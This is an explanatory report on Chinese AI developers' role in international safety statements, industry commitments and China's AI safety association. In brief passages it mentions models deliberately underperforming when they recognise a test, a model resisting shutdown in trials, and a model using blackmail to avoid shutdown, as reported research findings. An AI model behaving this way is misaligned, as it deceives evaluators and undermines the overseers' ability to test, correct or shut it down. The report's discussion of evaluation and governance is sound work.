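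Under the **deception** line, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines. This does not include ordinary falsehoods told to users. The line protects the tests for the other four, since a model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly. Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour with and without signs that it is being tested, but the problem remains unsolved, so for now passing a test is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call for evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being tested.

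A Chinese institution has already tested models against similar red lines. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early warning indicators for areas including self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. An accompanying report assessed 18 advanced models against them, according to Concordia AI. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement the year before. Developers in China could use the published method as a starting point for testing their own models.

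The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to register powerful models and large training runs. They asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research were among the signatories.

### Signatories by employer

The table counts the names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* by each person's first listed employer. "Others" includes think tanks, charities, governments, international bodies and people with no listed employer.

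| Statement | Total | Chinese companies | Foreign AI developers | Chinese universities and institutes | Foreign universities and institutes | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Beijing 2024 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Venice 2024 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 32 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

A separate directory of participants differs slightly. It adds McGurk at Oxford and Beijing and Zhang Ya-Qin at Venice, but no company employee.

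In Beijing, ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the statement alongside Zhipu's Zhang Peng. ByteDance rarely appears in such records and is missing from the Bletchley and Seoul lists. Li is a fellow of three scientific societies and may have been invited as a researcher. The other two signatories from business were Tian Tian, chief executive of the smaller AI company RealAI, and Edward Tian, an investor who chairs the AsiaInfo Group.

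In Venice, Tang Jie was the only signatory from a Chinese company. Tang is Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, and the list gives both posts. In Shanghai, Tian Tian signed again, alongside Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax signed any of the four statements. The organisers have not published a list of people who declined, so it is impossible to tell which companies refused and which were never invited.

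Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant in the Shanghai meeting, which the laboratory co-hosted. He is not on the list of signatories, though two of the laboratory's researchers are.

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) and the announcement from Zhang Ya-Qin's institute name only the four founders, so it is unclear whether anyone from a Chinese company signed the declaration.

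Two of the signatories at Shanghai came from the bodies behind the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024. Wei Kai heads the AI institute at CAICT and chairs a working group of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Hu Naying works at the same institute and chairs an AI governance group in the alliance. Both deal with Chinese developers in their jobs, so they may have a better chance than a professor of presenting the scientists' proposals to companies, although their signatures don't commit any company either.

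Some of the academics have worked in industry. Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who signed at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, spent a decade at Google. Yao's course at Tsinghua produced the founders of many leading Chinese technology companies, according to a New York Times report on the Venice meeting, reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*. These careers give the group contacts and inside knowledge but no authority over the companies. Baidu has no current employee on the lists.

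Even fewer American developers are represented. The only one is Anthropic, through Sam Bowman, a researcher who signed at Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who signed at Shanghai as head of the Center for AI Safety, also advised Elon Musk's xAI. IDAIS participants from every country are mainly academics, so the low number of Chinese executives does not indicate that they are especially reluctant to take part.

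### Two public appeals in 2025

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former heads of state and other prominent people backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted an international agreement on things AI must never do, such as impersonate a human or replicate itself, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. People could sign the call without attending a meeting, unlike an IDAIS statement.

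Tang Jie signed as the founder of Z.ai, Zhipu's international name. He is the only person from a Chinese model developer among the initial names in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, though the chairman of BAAI and two Tsinghua academics also signed. The initial names include eight employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and more than a dozen of Google DeepMind, most of them researchers and engineers.

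A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Zhang Peng signed it. The institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight developers and lists six signatures from current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none from those companies' leaders. Nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

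Zhipu's leaders sign the statements themselves, while the signatories from American companies are employees. One likely reason is that a founder needs no permission, whereas an employee of a Chinese company who signed a foreign petition might have to explain it to a manager. Public criticism of one's own industry is also more common in San Francisco than in Beijing. Neither reason explains why the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba, who would not need permission either, have not signed.

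Zhang's signature has some value as evidence because he signed three months before Zhipu's stock market listing in Hong Kong, and a ban on superintelligence would limit what a company like Zhipu could eventually build. But the appeal was addressed to the whole world and a ban was unlikely, so investors had little reason to worry. Signing also placed Zhang among famous scientists.

A later appeal drew many more industry signatures. More than 1,300 frontier developers and corporate leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Because the appeal was addressed to Washington, it is weak evidence of what Chinese developers would sign.

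### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore offers Chinese companies a less demanding way to take part. It has organised two international scientific exchanges on AI safety, in April 2025 and May 2026, and each led to an edition of the Singapore Consensus. The first edition sorted research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The second added society's resilience when prevention fails. It also has a companion report on AI agents, based partly on leading developers' practices.

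The 2026 edition credits more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include Xiao Yajun of Huawei, Liu Dapeng of Alibaba, Sunny Yuqing Sun of ByteDance, Yang Xiaofang of the payments company Ant Group and, once more, Tian Tian of RealAI. Two contributors are from CAICT, one of them Hu Naying. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also contributed. All of them contributed as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers.

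All four founders of IDAIS sit on the Singapore steering committee, but the Chinese companies involved are largely different. Huawei and Alibaba appear in the Singapore document but on none of the four IDAIS lists, while Zhipu, the most regular Chinese company at the red-line events, is absent from it. The Beijing statement would prohibit certain systems outright. Casper and Mindermann describe the Singapore document as a consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document", so a contributor from Huawei can agree that a problem needs study without accepting any limit on what Huawei builds.

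Even so, some of the Singapore priorities would demand a lot from companies that took them seriously. One is to test an open-weight model before release by retraining it to cause harm, as an attacker might. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the capability, and note that users can remove their safeguards. An employee of Alibaba, which releases Qwen models openly, contributed to the Singapore document, which describes this as an urgent research problem. The document does not show whether Alibaba changed any of its procedures.

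### The case for inviting scientists

One objection to the red-line statements is that the wrong people sign them, because professors don't decide when to train or release a model. A statement without Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek leaves out companies that could cross the red lines, no matter how many Turing Award winners support it.

Gardels defends the choice by comparing IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 and influenced several nuclear arms treaties. Gardels argues that the money flowing into AI has shifted control to "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can correct this. An executive would have a product to protect, and a meeting of competing executives would probably agree on weaker red lines.

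The comparison is weakened by the fact that private companies own most frontier models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons, so scientists who persuaded governments had reached the people in control. But the IDAIS signatories address their main demands to states, asking them to register models, require audits and close markets to offenders. In China, scientists could plausibly influence companies such as Tencent through regulators, even if the companies don't sign, because the state already makes companies file models before launch. The Carnegie Endowment also traces the creation of CnAISDA partly to Chinese scientists' involvement in international discussions of AI risk.

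The evidence of official enthusiasm in Beijing comes from the organisers, who do not name the officials. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed the Beijing statement, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and red lines. But the organisers had chosen the participants, many of whom had already warned about the dangers of AI, so their agreement is a poor guide to what an uninvited company would accept.

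The signatories Zhang Peng, Li Hang and Tang Jie worked for companies that would have to obey the rules they endorsed. That makes their signatures more informative than those of academics, who can call for industry to spend a third of its research budget on safety without paying for it themselves. But IDAIS gives them nothing further to do. The Beijing statement does not require signatories to report, and it sets no date by which Zhang should have persuaded Zhipu to adopt the red lines, whereas the Seoul commitments had a deadline.

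## The 2024 Chinese industry commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The newsletter AI Safety in China called this Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety to date. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek signed, although none of them had joined the Seoul commitments and none of their employees had signed an IDAIS statement. How much their signatures reveal depends on who asked for them and what the text requires.

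### The alliance and the ministry behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is one of the alliances through which the Chinese government brings together companies, universities and local governments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted hundreds of members, from large listed technology companies to little-known start-ups. It also found that the state sometimes uses the alliance to choose which companies receive subsidies.

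CAICT, a government research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, acts as the alliance's secretariat. The ministry also guides the alliance. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, according to a CAICT announcement reposted by the security news site Secrss (2025). The companies signed the pledge as "self-regulation", but CAICT drafted it and published it through the alliance, according to the institute's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The companies may have commented on drafts.

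No rule obliged companies to sign, and there is no known case of a company suffering because it refused. The likely consequences of refusing are indirect, since a company would risk its standing with a body that can influence subsidies and might have less say over future rules. Singer points out that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that expect a voluntary pledge to become law in this way have good reason to get involved early.

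Developers also depend on the goodwill of officials when they register a chatbot for public release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) explains that regulators get access to the model before launch, and that both the provincial and the national authority must approve it. The Cyberspace Administration runs this process, not the industry ministry, so a missing signature would not by itself block an application. Still, few companies would want to be known for refusing a safety pledge. Signing also added little work or risk, because registration already required safety tests and the pledge carried no penalties.

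The pressure evidently did not bring in every company. Moonshot, which has since become one of China's leading developers, is not among the 17 signatories or the five companies that joined by July 2025. The start-ups Baichuan and StepFun are also absent. It is unclear whether the alliance approached any of them. Their absence does not show indifference to safety. According to Concordia AI, the chief executives of Moonshot and Baichuan both spoke about extreme risks at a Beijing conference in June 2024. A StepFun co-founder later signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai.

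### The 17 signatories

The companies listed in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include many that do not build frontier models:

- Start-ups known for their general-purpose models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.
- Large technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of ByteDance.
- Older AI specialists: iFlytek in speech recognition, SenseTime and Megvii in image recognition, and Fourth Paradigm in business software.
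- The cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology.
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned.

The archived English version translates some names literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax under its Chinese company name, Xiyu.

Particular legal entities signed the commitments. ByteDance signed through Volcano Engine, so it is unclear whether the teams behind its Doubao chatbot consider themselves covered. The mix of companies may also have affected the content, since a telephone carrier and a face-recognition firm could hardly promise to set limits on frontier models they do not train.

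Zhipu was the only one of the 17 companies that had already signed the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI joined those commitments about six weeks after the Chinese pledge, which fits Singer's pattern of a domestic text first and an international one later.

### The six promises

1. Each company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety and security and sets up a specialised team. It defines "realistic safety risk baselines", takes appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, and manages risks throughout development and deployment.
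2. Before releasing or updating a model, the company has specialists attack it to find weaknesses. For large models, it concentrates on their understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on how they perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. The company protects its training data against poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data to corrupt the model. It encrypts operational data and restricts access, so that the model does not reveal business secrets or private information.
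4. The company monitors the software and hardware on which its AI runs, carries out regular simulated break-ins, and prepares emergency procedures that make clear who is responsible for what.
5. The company discloses its safety measures and tells the public what its models can do, where they are suitable, and what their limits and risks are.
6. The company researches the risks of new applications such as AI agents and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. These risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". It shares its findings and develops AI that helps with pressing social problems.

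The signatories also accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" in the preamble, but the text does not specify who would oversee them or how, and it sets no deadlines for the promises. CAICT later made a more specific request than anything in the pledge, asking the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks, according to the newsletter.

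### How the text compares with the Seoul commitments

Singer finds strong similarities between the two pledges, including some identical wording, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The table compares their provisions, using Roman numerals for the six Chinese promises.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Result |
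|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general | Chinese text is broader |
| Risk assessment | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Throughout development and deployment (I), with attack tests before release or update (II) | Match |
| Thresholds | Points at which a severe risk would become intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" (I), with no definition | Weak match |
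| Reducing risks | Safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds | Clear processes for reducing risks (I), not tied to any threshold | Partial match |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Nothing | Missing |
| Responsible staff | Staff and resources for the work | A named leader and a specialised team (I) | Match, with more detail in the Chinese text |
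| Outside evaluators | Consider their results and explain their role | General oversight by stakeholders, no outside testing | Mostly missing |
| Public information | Report on implementation and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks (V), with no framework or deadline | Partial match |
| Research | Research on the risks of frontier AI and use of AI for global challenges | Much the same, with agents and embodied AI as examples (VI) | Match |
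| Open-source releases | No specific duty | "Appropriate safety measures" (I) | Added |
| Training and user data | No comparable section | Protection against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access (III) | Added |
| Infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights | Simulated break-ins, monitoring and emergency plans for whole systems (IV) | Expanded |

The most important difference is that the Chinese text contains no promise to stop. It mentions baselines instead of thresholds, and the Chinese wording describes them as baselines that "fit actual needs". A developer might decide, for example, that its model must refuse 95 percent of the harmful requests in a test set, and retrain any model that falls short. Such a baseline would give the developer no guidance on a model that passes the test but could still help someone design a virus once they get around its refusals.

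The testing clause has a similar gap. It singles out a model's performance in fields such as medicine and law, where the obvious worry is mistakes. A company could test all five fields thoroughly without checking whether its model can attack a computer network. More capable models tend to do better on tests of reliability but may also be more dangerous, so good results in these fields would not show whether a model had crossed the Seoul thresholds.

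Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese pledge mentions open-source releases. The clause matters to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which publish the weights of many of their models. But each company decides for itself what counts as "appropriate", and the pledge gives no examples.

Singer saw these similarities as a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. China Media Project objects that the Communist Party's goals for AI constrain Chinese companies, and that the Chinese state's conception of safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The comparison supports part of each view. Both groups of companies promised to set up teams, attack their own models and disclose risks, but a company can apply these procedures to biological weapons or to politically sensitive answers. The Seoul signatories had to concentrate on severe risks, while the Chinese signatories can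 choose their own priorities, so even identical wording may lead to very different tests.

### The version reissued in July 2025

CAICT presented a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government-affiliated think tank. They issued it in the name of CnAISDA's members as the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Concordia AI found that the first five promises were unchanged, the sixth was revised and a seventh was added.

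Under the new promise on international cooperation, companies are to take an active part in global dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. They are also to support public education and skills training, so that fewer people miss out on the benefits of AI. The promise made attending foreign meetings an officially encouraged part of good corporate conduct. It is also easy to fulfil, because it does not specify which dialogues count, how senior the participants should be or what they should share.

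CAICT presented the sixth promise as an addition on preventing frontier risks. The new wording asks companies to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". But it drops the references to agents, embodied AI and "uncontrollable elements", the last of which was the closest the 2024 pledge came to mentioning loss of control. The revision therefore focuses more on people misusing AI and less on AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

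Concordia AI also notes that the Framework does not define the frontier risks it mentions. CAICT's leadership clearly had some in mind, since Yu warned at the session where the text appeared that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Naming those weapons in the sixth promise would have given companies something specific to test for. The Framework still has no thresholds and no promise to stop.

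The Framework appeared in Chinese and English, with slightly different introductions. The Chinese version describes self-discipline as key to winning the trust of society (*shehui xinren*, 社会信任), while the English refers to the trust of "the international community". The promises are substantially the same in both languages. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025) reproduced both texts on the technology news site ITHome four days after the launch, so Chinese readers could easily compare them.

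Meanwhile, a new website from CAICT and the alliance listed five more signatories to the original pledge: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. This brought the total to 22 without adding another leading developer of general-purpose models.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

Elmgren, Singer and Guest discussed the revised text in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) and wrote that some key stakeholders, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. Because DeepSeek had signed the first round, they took its absence as a reason for caution about Chinese companies' promises.

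A published reply called the article highly misleading. It argued that the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. It added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge, and cited CAICT's website.

CAICT's documents support the reply on the main point. The announcement names the institutes that released the Framework and lists no company signatures. According to the newsletter, CnAISDA's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. DeepSeek was therefore absent in the same way as Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, so its absence is not evidence of anything particular to DeepSeek.

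The later CAICT report also treats the two texts as separate. It gives the number of companies that signed the December 2024 pledge, but describes the Framework only as a text that CAICT took the lead in releasing. The companies' July 2025 disclosures follow the original six promises, which suggests they had not just signed a text with seven.

The confusion is understandable because CAICT said in its announcement that it would work with "signatory companies" to put the Framework into practice, which could suggest that companies had signed the new text. Concordia AI also mentions the five additional signatories among the changes in the updated version, but describes them as joining the original 17, so DeepSeek was still on the list.

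The reply is less accurate about what kind of document the Framework is. The Framework is a full set of promises, mostly carried over from 2024, which its authors call a code of conduct. The work plan is in the announcement, where CAICT lists testing and disclosure by companies as its next steps. So the Framework was a second version of the commitments, as Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote, but not a second round of signatures.

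CAICT reports that 18 companies published information about their practices in July 2025, but it does not name them. Since there were 22 signatories, at least four must have disclosed nothing, and it is unclear from these figures alone whether DeepSeek was one of them. A failure to disclose would be a better reason to doubt DeepSeek's commitment than the absence of its signature from a text that no company signed.

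### Developments in 2026

CAICT's January 2026 report still puts the number of signatories at 22, so the pledge gained none in the half-year after the Shanghai conference. The report also shows how differently CAICT views the Seoul commitments. It briefly summarizes them as a promise to complete specified tests before release, leaving out the thresholds and the promise to stop.

CAICT nevertheless recommends something similar elsewhere in the report, advising developers to define "risk criteria" for how much risk from frontier dangers they will accept. It cites OpenAI's framework as an example, describing it as allowing deployment only of models rated medium risk or lower. The advice is not binding, but a Chinese company that followed it would have much of what the pledge lacks.

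The institute also takes loss of control more seriously in the report than in either version of the pledge. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown. The chapter on specific industries covers more ordinary problems in banks, hospitals, transport, power plants and telephone networks. CAICT writes that global attention has moved from broad risks towards those that hold back industrial use.

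Some of the promises may not stay voluntary. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, with requirements on organisation, procedures and risk control that overlap with the first promise. It also proposes tests of whether companies' disclosures are true. Given what happened to the alliance's earlier pledge on algorithms and deepfakes, the signatories have reason to expect that officials will eventually turn parts of this one into requirements. If officials draw only on the existing text, those requirements will cover safety teams, testing and data protection, but not when a developer must stop.

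## China's AI safety association and the companies' place in it

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. In 2025, CAICT reissued the industry pledge in the association's name. The association has no known company members, and Chinese developers deal with it indirectly, mostly through its member institutions.

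### Origins and state backing

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a small group of well-connected Chinese experts then worked to create a counterpart. The idea came up in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to bid for the role, and several websites purported to represent a Chinese institute.

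Meanwhile, the foreign institutes formed a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among its ten initial members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports several theories for China's absence. Beijing may have moved too slowly, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

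CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and advises China's cabinet, chaired the meeting. He introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with the other institutes. The host's account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), mentions more than 60 experts. It names several organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American AI developers, but no Chinese company.

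The association's best-known figures are Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Fu wrote in a Hong Kong newspaper that it had government support. According to Concordia AI, the first official to confirm this publicly was Huo Fupeng, in a speech in July 2025. Huo directs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the commission might be the association's patron. Huo's speech makes their guess more plausible, but it is still unclear which part of the government, if any, the association answers to.

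The association presents itself slightly differently at home and abroad. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be meant to emphasise safety to foreigners and development to Chinese audiences. They also reprint part of the launch document in both languages. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text, like the Chinese companies' pledge, mentions no thresholds and calls only for warnings about such systems. The difference may just be loose translation, since both versions mention red lines and existential risk.

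### The members

DigiChina took the following list from the association's website:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number the association uses
- Peking University
- The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI, a government-backed research institute
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, also government-backed
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped organise the Paris launch
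- CAICT, the think tank behind the industry pledge
- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which, like CAICT, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

The host's account of the Paris launch lists the same eight followed by "etc.", so there may be others. But the host's report on a July 2026 meeting again lists these eight as founders and names no company, so a major developer is unlikely to have joined unnoticed.

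Other Chinese bodies concerned with AI safety do admit companies. The World Internet Conference, a state-backed organisation, has a safety and governance programme. Its *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Alibaba, Kingsoft Cloud and Lenovo alongside CAICT. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei were among the companies that initiated the China Cyberspace Security Association's committee on AI security governance. Gao reported in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory were among the committee's 58 founding members.

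CnAISDA therefore probably left companies out deliberately. It wants foreign governments' institutes to treat it as an equal, and it would look less suitable with Alibaba or Huawei as members. Leaving companies out also spares the government from deciding which developers should represent China. Singer and colleagues explain the association's network structure in a similar way, saying it let the government avoid choosing one of several competing research institutions over the others.

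### How companies are connected to it

CAICT provides the broadest connection because it runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance now has 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). Wei Kai of CAICT heads the alliance's general group, and CnAISDA's website lists him among its leading figures. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set of commitments on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* credits the alliance with leading that effort.

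At the Paris launch, Wei Liang, vice president of the official think tank CAICT, cited the December 2024 pledge as evidence that Chinese industry was taking the initiative on safety. The foreign audience heard about the companies' promises from him, and no company had to answer questions about them.

The link through CCID is less obvious. CCID coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, but had little to do with AI before 2025. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may represent the interests of industrial development against those of safety. Its known contacts are with chip companies, not model developers.

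Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, was the one person from a leading developer who spoke at the launch. The programme introduced Tang as a Tsinghua professor. Tang described five levels of artificial general intelligence, from pretrained language models to consciousness, and placed current systems between the second and third. Tang also called for safety strategies at the level of the model, the individual and the nation. The Institute for AI International Governance records no remark about Zhipu's own safety framework, although the Seoul commitments required the company to publish one by that summit. As a professor, Tang could speak about safety in general without having to account for Zhipu's commitment.

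Companies can also gain from the association's advocacy without belonging to it. In her article on the launch, Fu defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. This position suits open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.

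Some members also work with companies on technical problems. Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group published a security framework for OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT called this a new kind of "content security risk", so the test covered what the model might say, not whether it could help build a weapon. Neither project appears to have depended on CnAISDA.

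### Who may test a model before release

The British and American institutes test companies' models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The British institute began with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. It could see a model before release only with the developer's consent. The Bletchley testing plan was a political agreement and gave no institute the legal power to demand a model.

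CnAISDA does no testing of its own and has no known right to request a model. According to AI Frontiers, it still had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025. In China, CAICT and the regulator divide the work that a safety institute might do.

| Body | Does it test models before release? | By what right? |
|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Yes, some models | Developers' consent |
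| CnAISDA | No | None known |
| CAICT | It tests models, but not necessarily before release | Companies register for its tests |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | It reviews chatbots before public launch | Regulation |

CAICT invites companies to register their models for assessment, then issues certificates and publishes the results, most of them anonymously. In July 2025 it published an assessment of 15 models for writing computer code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". These developers publish many of their models' weights, so CAICT may not have needed their cooperation. If it used the published versions, it tested them after release, too late to stop unsafe models from spreading.

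The Cyberspace Administration has the legal power that the other bodies lack, but the safety assessment required by its 2023 rules focuses on politically sensitive content. ChinAI also cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, on the rules for frontier models. These rules do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

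A Chinese developer can attend a CnAISDA meeting without worrying that its host will ask to examine its next model. It risks less there than it does with its own regulator, or than an American company does with the British institute. This makes it easier to persuade companies to attend, but their attendance is also weaker evidence of their intentions.

### Activities since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, where CAICT presented the revised industry pledge. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of CAICT and CCID. Concordia AI says people from industry took part, but none of the notable speakers it names came from a Chinese developer. The association's other panels at the conference covered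 ways to verify international AI agreements and the risks from interactions among many AI agents.

China kept a lower profile at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, reports that China sent a smaller delegation than to Paris and made fewer speeches, which mostly repeated earlier positions. IAPS contrasts this with the visible launch of CnAISDA a year before. The Chinese New Year holiday may partly explain the lower profile.

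On 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure during the World AI Conference. Its co-hosts were three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. The fullest account is *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by the Institute for AI International Governance, one of the Tsinghua co-hosts.

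Yao opened with three categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over AI systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models. Xue discussed how to assess a country's AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke on safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. Such models usually grade how well developed an organisation's procedures are, so customers or regulators could one day use this one to compare developers. The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards.

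More than 70 people attended, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. The account also lists "enterprises" among the participants' employers but names no company, and it identifies none of the named speakers as a company representative. There is no public evidence that anyone from Zhipu or Alibaba attended, though someone may have.

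The host published its account four days later. It contains no joint statement, test results or promises by companies. Despite the title, it also gives no details of any discussion about infrastructure such as power grids or hospitals. The meeting may have been useful to those present, but outsiders can't use the account to hold a developer accountable.

### Diplomatic channel or domestic safety system?

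Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the association's main function was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably supported it in order to take part in global discussions. In AI Frontiers that October, they described the association as a platform for engagement, not a system of supervision, based on its stated purpose, its lack of resources and its English-only website. The July 2026 meeting fits this view, since foreign delegations and embassy officials attended and the agenda included international recognition of standards.

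CnAISDA may lose even its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, came into being on 16 July 2026. When CnAISDA held its closed-door dialogue two days later, the hosts still described CnAISDA as representing China, so the new organisation had not replaced it by then.

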